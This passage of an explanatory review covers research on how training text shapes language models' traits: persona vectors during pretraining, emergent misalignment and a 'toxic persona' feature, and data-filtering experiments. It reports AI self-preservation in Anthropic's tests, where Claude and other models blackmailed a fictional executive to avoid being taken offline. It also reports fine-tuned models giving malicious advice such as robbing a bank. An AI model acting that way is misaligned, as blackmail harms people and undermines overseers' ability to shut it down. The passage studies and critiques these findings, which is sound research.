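Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the method to 17 checkpoints, or saved copies, from the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. They studied evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. For each trait, they generated 100 completions per side to extract the vector, then tested it on 20 separate neutral prompts, with ten completions per prompt.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 12 or 13 billion tokens. They may have formed earlier, because the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text. The effect of the evil vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest this is because evil is simple and common online, whereas humour takes more linguistic skill. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't count how often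 either trait occurs in the corpus.

Vectors taken from a model that had completed only a small part of pretraining could also push the fully post-trained assistant towards the trait, although later vectors generally had more effect. The vectors changed direction considerably over training, and most of that change came early. The earliest vectors scored about 0.3 against their final versions, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated.

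SFT weakened only the impoliteness vector, while the evil and sycophancy vectors weakened during DPO. The evil vector seemed to strengthen after SFT, but the researchers suspect this was a measurement artifact. A final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers had little further effect.

The content of a trait also shifted. Sadism became more common early in pretraining in the completions behind the evil vector, and sycophantic completions became less likely to avoid addressing a problematic view directly. The vectors also depended on how the researchers elicited the trait. They used dialogues and short stories as well as descriptions of Alex, and the resulting evil vectors had similarity scores below 0.5 with one another. Even so, almost every combination of vector and test format produced a significant effect. "Evil" in this model therefore looks more like a family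 of related directions than a single direction. The effects were moderate. Description-based vectors raised the final base model's average evil score by 12.8 points out of 100, from 1.6.

The researchers repeated the analysis on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model trained on a different corpus. Vectors were present at the earliest available checkpoint and carried over to the finished assistant, but that checkpoint came after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, so the researchers couldn't use Apertus to confirm the 0.22% figure. Apertus's post-training weakened most traits less than OLMo 3's did. The exception was evil, for which vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished model. The decline in indirect sycophancy didn't recur.

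This is good evidence that post-training inherits traits from pretraining. It shows when the traits form but not which texts form them, a question the researchers leave to future work. The first 12 billion tokens would have included forum threads, novels, news and blogs, any of which could have taught the model what malice sounds like. Because the traits form early, researchers could test the influence of forum text by comparing the vectors from short training runs with and without it, at a small fraction of the cost of full pretraining. None of the four traits is neediness, so it is not known when a model learns to plead with users who say goodbye.

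### Emergent misalignment and the "toxic persona"

Researchers can also use fine-tuning to see which inherited traits a model draws on. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on the wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. After training on bad car maintenance advice, for instance, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than the obviously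 wrong ones.

A version of GPT-4o without safety training reacted in much the same way, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing that training. It also appeared in o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, the team suggests that training may draw on a representation the model already has. In its written reasoning, the retrained o3-mini sometimes said it had a "bad boy persona".

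To look for that representation, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, which gave them 2.1 million features. They compared the features' average activity on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then steered the model with each of these and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. They named the most influential one the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the retrained versions.

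The team interpreted the features by finding the texts that activated them most. Marks and colleagues report that, for the toxic persona, these were "quotes from morally questionable characters" in pretraining documents. That description fits fiction and reported speech at least as well as it fits angry forum posts. The ranking is limited, though, because the researchers searched open datasets instead of GPT-4o's full corpus. One of these datasets, WebText, contains few of Reddit's own threads. Also, the texts that activate a feature may not be the ones that created it.

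Marks and colleagues count emergent misalignment among their best evidence, since a person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. A commenter replied that they could have explained a model that stayed friendly just as easily, because most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better. A co-author answered that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes, and estimated that about a sixth insert an unrequested command that opens a file to every user. He also argued that the theory predicts a rise in malice compared with the original model, whatever the starting level.

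Under Bayes' rule, how far insecure code shifts a model towards a malicious persona depends on the assumed probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of the candidate personas are competent and honest, 9% careless and 1% malicious, and that they would write a given piece of insecure code with probabilities of 1%, 30% and 90%. One example makes malice more likely, as the author says, raising its probability from 1% to 20%, but carelessness rises to 60% and remains the more likely explanation. After three examples, malice is three times as likely as carelessness. Thousands of examples would make malice practically certain, yet the author notes that retrained models are still malicious only rarely, so fine-tuning can't literally be a simple Bayesian update. The theory gets the direction of the change right, but it needs predictions made in advance to show that it could have been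 wrong. The commenter conceded that another result was harder to explain away, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained models on the texts that activate such features. They first trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. This training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those for empathy and the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature in the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than the harmful training had. Steering randomly chosen features had almost no such effect in the three models where the team tested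 it.

The team then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features that caused misalignment. The four models' developers haven't disclosed their training data, so the team used documents from an open corpus instead. The top results were mostly stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did.

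One explanation, based on the persona selection model, is that a story about a villain is evidence about the villain, while a villainous answer to a user is evidence about the Assistant. Vetter and colleagues note that the machine-written phrasing could also be responsible, and their comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues also found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the retrained model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Both results concern fine-tuning on a finished model, where a few thousand documents have to change habits the model already has. They don't rule out that the same stories, spread through the pretraining data, helped form the features.

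## Experiments that change the training text and measure the change in tone

Repeating pretraining is expensive, so most researchers who test whether a kind of text causes a manner of speaking train copies of an existing model a little further, each on different text, and compare the results. They call this continued pretraining when the extra training uses ordinary text, as in pretraining. The main experiments have measured personality scores, sentiment and agreement with offensive remarks, but not neediness.

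### Chatbots built from conversations

Some dialogue models of around 2020 were trained almost entirely on conversation, so they are a natural place to look for behaviour picked up from training text. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had two models reply to each of 2,000 Reddit threads. The models were GPT-3 and DialoGPT, a 345-million-parameter model trained on 147 million Reddit threads. Crowd workers then marked which comments were offensive and whether each reply agreed with the comments before it.

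Reddit users' replies agreed with offensive comments 42% of the time and with safe ones 13% of the time. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment tend not to answer it, so most replies come from people who agree. If that is right, the models' tendency to agree reflects who chose to reply. Filtering out rude words doesn't remove this tendency. DialoGPT still agreed with offensive comments too often, even though its developers had excluded threads with offensive phrases. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66% of the Reddit users' offensive replies.

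This comparison doesn't isolate Reddit as the cause, because it includes no dialogue model trained on other conversations. GPT-3, whose listed sources included no social-media dataset, showed the same pattern. However, its prompt presented the task as continuing a Reddit conversation, which may have been enough to elicit the pattern.

The researchers came closer to a causal test when they trained DialoGPT further on selected threads. After training on inoffensive replies, it gave offensive replies to 16.0% of 500 offensive test threads, down from 29.6%, but it agreed with the previous comment more often, in 18.4% of threads, up from 13.8%. Training on replies that were both inoffensive and neutral towards the previous comment cut agreement to 9.0%. The choice of text clearly mattered, but no version was trained on the same amount of unselected Reddit text, so some of the change could come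 from the extra training itself. The counts also came from automatic classifiers, and the one for agreement was weak. When human annotators checked 250 threads, they found a smaller fall in agreement, from 21.2% to 17.2%.

The behaviour of Facebook's Blender chatbot is hard to blame on Reddit alone. Blender learned from 1.5 billion Reddit threads and then from 5,000 polite conversations between crowd workers. Annotators found it the least offensive of the four models they compared, but also the most likely to agree with an offensive comment, at 26.0%. Many of these replies opened with something like "I know right?" That friendliness probably came from the polite conversations, although Blender was also much larger than DialoGPT.

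Scatter Lab trained its South Korean chatbot, Lee Luda, on far more intimate text. It released the chatbot on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the country's privacy regulator found that the training data included about 9.4 billion private messages from 600,000 people, collected through two of the company's other apps. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* describes them as messages between real couples. Scatter Lab suspended the chatbot after 19 days, following complaints about racist, homophobic and ableist remarks.

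Luda is probably the most direct known case of intimate text producing an intimate persona, because the model selected each reply from a Scatter Lab database of 100 million messages from women in their twenties. An affectionate line from Luda was therefore one that a woman had sent, presumably often to her partner. Anyone with access to the database could have traced the line to its source and deleted the message to stop Luda from repeating it, neither of which is possible with a chatbot that generates its replies.

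The messages don't explain everything about Luda. The company chose whose messages to include based on the character it wanted, so the persona was also a product decision. DW also writes that users effectively "hijacked" the chatbot. If so, their conversations with it also help explain its worst remarks.

A second version, released in October 2022, generates its replies, and Scatter Lab blocks it from using sentences that people wrote. According to company figures reported in Asia Economy's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, 99.56% of replies in a random sample were safe, and weekly conversation per user was about 40% higher than with the first version. Users evidently kept talking without copied messages. But Scatter Lab changed the method, the treatment of the data and the safety measures together, so the comparison can't show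 how much the couples' messages still contributed.

### Personality scores after continued pretraining

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), Xing, Hong and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on four finished assistant models, using posts from X (formerly Twitter). In the main version, "junk" posts had under 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined. Control posts had over 100 tokens and no reactions. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens, and training made three passes through it. This continued pretraining made the models worse at following instructions, so the researchers then trained every model on the same 5,000 instruction examples.

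The researchers measured personality with TRAIT, a multiple-choice test that describes situations and offers possible responses. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Psychopathy: junk | Control | Original | Narcissism: junk | Control | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 75.7 | 39.7 | 2.2 | 47.0 | 21.9 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.3 | 14.2 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.2 | 4.4 | 9.5 | 30.0 | 19.9 | 20.0 |
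| Qwen3 4B | 2.1 | 0.8 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 12.0 | 27.4 |

The effect of junk posts on a model's personality scores depends heavily on the model. Junk posts led to higher psychopathy scores than control posts in all four models and higher narcissism scores in three, but only Llama's psychopathy score became very large. It rose from 2.2 to 75.7, and about half of that rise also appeared with the control posts. In Qwen3 4B, both kinds of post lowered the psychopathy score almost to zero.

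The experiment also doesn't show which feature of the junk posts matters. They were shorter and more popular than the control posts. Automatic classifiers also rated them as angrier and more negative, and words like "I" and "my" were about four times as common in them. Xing and colleagues treat these differences only as possible contributors. They did separate length from popularity in a safety test, in which GPT-4o rated Llama's replies to harmful requests. Short posts raised the risk score by 28.6 points compared with long ones, while popular posts raised it by only 6.4 compared with unpopular ones. They report no such comparison for the personality scores, so part of the supposed social-media effect on personality may be an effect of very short texts.

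In a second version, GPT-4o mini sorted the posts by quality instead. Low-quality posts raised Llama's psychopathy score to 46.1, against 25.8 for the high-quality ones, but they also made it score as more agreeable and less narcissistic. Replacing a fifth of the junk with high-quality posts brought psychopathy down to 9.3, well below the score for high-quality posts alone. The harm done by junk can't explain that drop, which suggests that the scores vary a good deal from one training run to the next. This should lower confidence in the 75.7 as well.

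Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, compared a wider range of text. They trained eleven variants of the base Llama-3-8B model, each on about 68.6 million tokens from one to three sources, such as legal opinions, classic books, or company emails combined with forum discussions. They then gave each variant about 1,000 items, scored from 1 to 5, from the Machine Personality Inventory, a questionnaire on the "Big Five" human personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

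Extraversion fell in all eleven variants, from 3.33 to between 2.91 and 3.16, and neuroticism fell in ten. Because sources as different as novels and court opinions moved scores in the same direction, the most likely common cause is the further training itself. The study didn't include a variant trained on a general mixture of text, which would have shown how much of the change came from further training alone. The three variants whose text included Stack Exchange or Hacker News, a technology forum, had no personality in common. Two scored slightly higher than the original model on agreeableness, and one scored lower.

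The paper also claims that features of the training text cause the resulting traits, with frequent imperatives ("Fix the syntax error") increasing extraversion, but its own tables contradict this. Imperatives were most common in the mathematical text, at 12.1% of sentences, nearly double the next-highest rate. The variant trained on that text scored 2.99 for extraversion, below the original model and slightly below the average for the variants. Across all eleven variants, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.3 between the frequency of imperatives and extraversion.

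Wang, Zhuang and Liu also expected text that swings between positive and negative sentiment to raise neuroticism, but that correlation is about −0.3 too, and the variant trained on classic books had the largest swings and the lowest neuroticism. With eleven variants, neither correlation can be distinguished from zero. The researchers explain the exceptions with combinations of features, arguing for example that the "we" of mathematical writing makes a model cooperative. With five features and so few variants, it is easy to find a combination that fits almost any result. Testing the claim about imperatives would require rewriting the imperatives in one corpus, leaving the rest of the text unchanged, and training a model on each version.

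### Measuring the replies themselves

Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026), in *RedditPersona*, examined what a model writes instead of giving it a questionnaire. They collected over 16 million comments from 112 subreddits about urban well-being and used them to adapt Granite 4.1-3B, a small IBM model. In each training example, the system prompt named the community, the user's message contained a Reddit post and earlier comments, and a real community member's reply served as the assistant's answer. The team tried five ways of dividing users into communities and trained an adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each, plus one on all the data undivided.

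An automatic tool then scored the sentiment of the generated replies, and the researchers compared the spread of scores with that of real comments, using a measure on which 0 means the two are identical. The original model scored 0.302, the adapter for undivided Reddit text 0.090, and the five community adapters between 0.067 and 0.113. Training on Reddit replies therefore moved the model's emotional tone most of the way towards Reddit's. Dividing the text into communities made little further difference, and two of the five community adapters scored slightly worse than the undivided one.

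The replies carried some trace of their community. For the adapter that used subreddits as communities, a classifier based on word frequencies identified the right subreddit out of ten with a score of 0.262, about 2.6 times what guessing would achieve. But it may have recognised topics rather than writing style. Ghaffari and colleagues also report no such score for the original model with the same system prompt, so the community's name in the prompt may explain part of the result.

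This study is the clearest evidence among these studies that forum text can change a model's tone, but it used forum replies as example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Under the persona selection model, that makes the replies evidence about the Assistant, which they would not be in a pretraining corpus. The study also has no adapter trained on conversations from outside Reddit, and its sentiment measure shows only how closely the model's replies resemble Reddit, not whether they became colder, warmer or more hostile.

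### Whether questionnaires measure behaviour

Personality questionnaires rely on people knowing something about themselves and answering accordingly, but a model can produce an answer that matches no pattern in its behaviour. This is a serious problem for *Experiences Build Characters*. Random choices from 1 to 5 would have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The original Llama's means ranged from 3.07 to 3.33 and its standard deviations from 1.32 to 1.44, so its answers look very much like guesses. That isn't surprising for a base model, which has had no training in answering questions about itself.

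Some of the differences between variants are probably too large to be due to chance. For example, the variant trained on biomedical papers and Wikipedia scored 3.27 for openness, while the one trained on legal opinions scored 2.77. But if further training made a model favour certain answer options regardless of the question, its scores could change even if its personality did not. The paper reports no check for this.

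TRAIT is a better test. It expands standard questionnaire items into about 1,600 descriptions, each with five detailed situations written by GPT-4, so the model has to choose what to do rather than describe itself. Xing and colleagues argue that these choices reveal a model's personality, and cite evidence that the results hold when the prompts are reworded. That evidence shows the test is consistent, but not that the choices predict how the model talks to a user. The model also picks from ready-made options, so it never has to produce a tone of its own.

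The TRAIT scores of the models trained on junk posts reflect something systematic, not just bad answers. Llama scored 89.2 for conscientiousness before the junk posts and 89.8 after, which random answers would be very unlikely to produce. Random answers could have raised its psychopathy score from almost nothing, and its reasoning did decline after the junk posts. It is less clear whether the change should be called "psychopathy", since people who score high on psychopathy tend to score low on conscientiousness.

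The safety tests are a partial check, because they use replies that the models wrote themselves. On one set of harmful requests, Llama's risk score was 88.8 after junk posts and 68.0 after control posts. For the smallest Qwen, the scores were 88.0 and 71.2. The difference was 7.4 points for Qwen3 4B and only 1.2 for Qwen2.5 7B. So the junk posts changed behaviour as well as test answers, at least in some models. However, these tests don't measure tone, because a chatbot can comply with a harmful request in a pleasant voice.

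Neuroticism, which covers anxiety and worry, is the trait closest to neediness on either questionnaire. The results don't support the idea that social-media text makes models anxious. Llama's neuroticism score was 28.7 after junk posts and 24.2 after control posts, but all three Qwen models scored lower after junk posts, one of them by only half a point. Anxious people also aren't necessarily clingy. The goodbye test that De Freitas and colleagues used on companion apps would measure neediness much more directly. Researchers could say goodbye to each retrained model a few hundred times and count the pleading replies.

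### Late doses and diluted text

A more general objection applies even to studies that measure replies well. All the studies add the text in concentrated form at the end of training, whereas pretraining mixes it with everything else. In the junk experiment, the models received only posts from X during continued pretraining. A model can then lower its penalty by expecting every text to sound like a post, since there are no textbooks or news articles for which that expectation would be wrong. In ordinary pretraining, it can lower its penalty more by learning when a text is likely to sound like a post. Adding the text late may therefore change how a chatbot sounds by default, while including the same text in pretraining may mostly teach the model a style to use where it fits. This follows from how the training works, but none of these studies tested it.

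On the other hand, a short experiment could understate the influence of training text, because some effects may only build up over far more of it. If forums and comments make up about 7% of OLMo 3's pretraining mixture, as estimated earlier from the shares in a similar crawl, the model trained on roughly 415 billion tokens of them, about 340,000 times the 1.22 million tokens in the junk set.

Xing and colleagues also trained Llama on mixtures of junk and control posts, which provides some evidence on the effect of concentration. With 20% junk, its scores for psychopathy, narcissism and agreeableness were all within half a point of the scores with none. Narcissism then rose steadily with the share of junk. Psychopathy was lower at 50% junk than with control posts alone, then jumped to 74.1 at 80%. Forums and comments make up around 9% of a typical web crawl, well below the share at which junk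 visibly affected Llama's personality scores. But the mixtures with a smaller share of junk also contained less junk in total, and all of it came at the end of training, so this is only a hint about pretraining.

The damage done by junk posts also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model's weights. On a test of finding information in long texts, Llama scored 18.7 points lower after junk than after control posts at the standard rate, but only 4.3 points lower at a tenth of that rate. The paper doesn't give personality scores for rates other than the standard one.

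The effects of text added late in training can still be hard to reverse. The researchers tried to repair Llama with 50,000 instruction examples, ten times the usual number, and with up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. Even the best result left its risk score for harmful requests 17.4 points above the original model's. The experiment is directly relevant to developers who update a finished model with recent social-media posts, because they also add the text late.

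Changing the text during pretraining is a better way to test claims about the original corpus. Minder and colleagues excluded harmful documents from the training objective. Other researchers have changed the text about AI, or added posts from the forum 4chan to make toxicity easier to remove later.

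## Text about AI as a source of AI behaviour

Web corpora contain a lot of writing about AI, including news reports, research papers, forum arguments about the future, and stories in which computers refuse to be switched off. This text could affect a chatbot through what it describes as well as through its style. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 begs an astronaut to stop disconnecting it, which is an example of how a machine acts when someone wants to stop using it. A model whose instructions begin "You are an AI assistant" has to predict what an AI assistant would write next, and descriptions of AIs are an obvious guide. It could therefore learn to plead with users even if its corpus contained no forum posts in which people plead.

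The harmful form of this effect is called self-fulfilling misalignment, a term that *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) takes from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what developers want from the model, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. If the training data mostly shows AIs doing these things, a model playing an AI may do them too. The best-known supposed example is a series of tests in which Anthropic's Claude blackmailed a fictional executive.

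### The blackmail tests

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* describes how, in 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in charge of the email system of an invented company, Summit Bridge. The emails showed that an executive named Kyle Johnson was about to take the model offline, and implied that he was having an affair. Anthropic had also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

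Models from other companies also resorted to blackmail. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) gives a rate of 96% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The similarity might come from web text that all five companies presumably used, or from the test itself, which gave all five models the same scenario with a goal, a threat to that goal and a damaging secret. The rates apply to this scenario and do not measure how often a chatbot would threaten an ordinary user.

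The written reasoning of models that resorted to blackmail doesn't show whether they learned the behaviour from text about AI. In one example, the model's goal was to serve American interests, and it reasoned that it could no longer do so once the company had decommissioned it. It acknowledged that using someone's affair "could be considered blackmail", but put its goal first. The model could have learned to reason this way from stories about evil computers or from corporate thrillers about ambitious employees.

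### Why Anthropic blames the pretraining prior

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) gives Anthropic's explanation. The researchers had started with three hypotheses. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Another part of post-training, aimed at the model's capabilities, might have generalised badly. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on behaviour it had learned in pretraining.

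The researchers now attribute the blackmail largely to gaps in safety training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chat conversations, but in the blackmail test the model acted through software tools. They argue that because post-training hadn't clearly taught Claude how to act in this setting, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it by predicting what an AI character would do.

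Their most direct evidence comes from changing the AI's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI was named Claude than when it had one of several randomly chosen names, though the rate for Claude was still quite high. This fits the idea that post-training had attached good behaviour to one character, and that the model drew on expectations learned before post-training when it played another. The result doesn't show which texts those expectations came from.

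The researchers have less evidence against the other two hypotheses. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for general readers, describes a scaled-down version of post-training that concentrated on safety data, run on a smaller model. The misalignment rate fell slightly and soon levelled off. Kutasov and colleagues found that misalignment also decreased during reinforcement learning on tasks about harmlessness, even in a model without their new training data. If the safety rewards had been reinforcing blackmail, the rate should have risen. But neither result is much evidence about the second hypothesis, because the reinforcement learning concentrated on safety and not on the capability training that might have generalised badly.

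### What reduced the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of additional training, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, or their base models. Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have read about the test. The main results were:

| Added training | What the test measured | Rate before | Rate after |
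|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining to misbehave (30 million tokens) | Average of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime | 22% | 15% |
| Similar transcripts in which the assistant also gives ethical reasons | Same average | 22% | About 3% |
| A larger set with reasons (85 million tokens) | Same average | 22% | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma (3 million tokens) | Same average | 22% | About 1% |
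| Documents about Claude's constitution, with stories of well-behaved AIs | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |

The first result is surprising because every transcript showed the right choice in a situation very similar to the test. The researchers added instructions to the system prompt, such as to act openly and respect established rules, so that the replies would include reasons. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to reason that way without them.

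The advice data had about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of transcripts but worked as well, even though the user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers left out that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

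These transcripts show that better examples can fill a gap in post-training, but the constitutional documents and stories are more direct evidence of whether text about AI affects behaviour. The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which continues a base model's training on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text. They first trained the model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow the constitution, then on a generic set of chat examples. It did significantly better on the tests than a model given only the chat examples, although the stories weren't about blackmail or the other test situations.

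Later experiments combined more stories with documents about the constitution, such as blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts. Adding about 12,000 stories cut misalignment to between a third and three-quarters of the rate with the documents alone. In many of these stories, the AI set healthy boundaries or handled self-criticism calmly during difficult but ordinary conversations. They look like a promising way to make a chatbot less needy, but the reported results concern blackmail and similar misconduct. The researchers also don't know whether the psychological content mattered, or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

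Even after training on documents that describe Claude by name, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore learn how a text describes an AI character without fully adopting that character.

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the blackmail test. Silicon Canals cites two qualifications from the company's footnotes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was just above zero but below 1%, and later models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the test. Text about AI may therefore have affected the measurement too, since a model trained on such descriptions could recognise the scenario. This makes the newer models' perfect scores harder to interpret, but it doesn't undermine the experiments on older models.

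### Why the fiction explanation is an inference

Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction. They didn't test this by retraining the model without science fiction in the pretraining corpus. Their experiments show that adding stories about good AIs reduces misalignment. But those stories might also have helped if Claude had learned blackmail from crime novels or worked it out from the goal in its prompt, because a model that expects AIs to act honestly would still have a reason to decline.

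The first story experiment also doesn't show that the stories worked because they were about AI, since the comparison model skipped the document training altogether. Stories about honest accountants might have produced some of the same improvement. Another useful check would be to make the threatened character a human employee about to be fired. If the model blackmailed Kyle just as often in that role, stories about AI would be a less convincing explanation for the blackmail.

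The explanation became less hedged as it spread. In a post on X quoted by The Indian Express, Anthropic said it believed that Claude had originally picked up the blackmail from online writing about evil AIs that want to survive. Online writing is a broader category than science fiction, and "we believe" sounds more certain than "most likely". The Next Web then reported that the company had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction. It added Reddit threads about Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, and fan fiction about HAL, neither of which appears in the researchers' account. Later in the article, it said the explanation might not be complete. A TechCrunch headline, reposted on Slashdot as *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, left out the uncertainty.

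Silicon Canals also presented science fiction as a proven cause, then corrected its article on 3 October 2026. Others objected that Anthropic was shifting the blame. Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* suggests that a critic might ask why the company blames humanity's collected writing instead of taking responsibility. That is a fair response to the post on X, but the technical account puts much of the responsibility on Anthropic's own safety training, which hardly covered models that use tools.

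### A controlled test of text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested the underlying idea by changing the pretraining corpus. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more tokens in a midtraining stage. One model was trained on the ordinary corpus. For another, they used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, along with negative mentions of other intelligent non-human characters. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, which they replaced by repeating some of the rest. Two more models were trained on the ordinary corpus plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well.

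The researchers then gave each base model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. For 2,671 scenarios, drawn from sources such as blog posts and podcasts, the added documents described AIs in similar situations, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect carried over to new situations. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

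| Pretraining corpus | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows compare models trained with and without the suspect text, a comparison missing from the Claude research. Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points on one set of scenarios and 18 on the other. This is good evidence that ordinary writing about AI can influence how a model behaves when cast as an AI. The filter removed news, technical writing and online discussion as well as fiction, so the result doesn't show that fiction is the cause.

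There are other reasons for caution. Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run per corpus, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance. They also report no control in which they replaced a random 9.3% of the text. The models were small, and choosing between two written options is much easier than carrying out a blackmail attempt by email.

A model choosing at random would have a misalignment rate of 50% on this test. The model trained on the ordinary corpus was fairly close to that rate, and adding millions of documents about misbehaving AIs brought it to 51%. The added documents made no difference on scenarios without matching documents. Training on them seems to have made the model about as likely to choose the misaligned option as the aligned one, but it didn't make the model consistently prefer to misbehave.

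Adding examples of good AI behaviour had a much larger effect than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues point out that their positive documents often showed an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model's training data rarely showed an AI facing such a decision. This may explain the difference.

### What survives post-training

The researchers then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO). This post-training reduced the difference between the model trained on the ordinary corpus and the one also trained on text about well-behaved AIs, but did not remove it. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the first model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the second 9%.

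More surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs was less misaligned after post-training than the model trained on the ordinary corpus. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. This is the opposite of a simple self-fulfilling prophecy, so more text about bad AIs doesn't necessarily produce a worse chatbot. However, when the researchers added such documents late in training, some of the increase in misalignment survived post-training.

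Tice and colleagues also compared adding the positive documents throughout pretraining with adding about a tenth as much text late, either only during midtraining or only in a final round of continued pretraining. In the base models, the late additions generally had a larger effect. This supports the earlier concern that experiments adding concentrated text at the end of training may exaggerate the effect of the same text spread through a corpus. The difference largely disappeared after post-training, when the misalignment rate was 13.2% for documents added throughout and 15.2% for those added in the final round.

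The study also gives some reason to doubt that fiction is an especially powerful influence. In a separate test, the researchers added stories to midtraining, including classics rewritten to feature a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories reduced misalignment far less than the documents written around the test scenarios. This may be because stories devote many tokens to plot and scenery, or because the other documents were closer to the test. Anthropic's stories did improve Claude without resembling the test, but Claude is a much more capable model, and the stories demonstrated the constitution's principles in detail. Neither study tested stories about evil AIs separately from other negative text, so comparing them doesn't show how much science fiction contributes.

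The personality results may be more relevant to a chatbot's tone than the misalignment rates. The researchers told the base models they were AIs and gave them TRAIT, the multiple-choice test also used in the experiments on posts from X. The different corpora made very little difference to the "Big Five" traits. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced scores for psychopathy and for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. But removing text about AI raised the scores for dark traits like these, probably because the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should answer and was closer to guessing. So text about AI affected some choices about harm without much changing the models' general personality, at least as measured by this test.

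### Did stories about Sydney shape later models?

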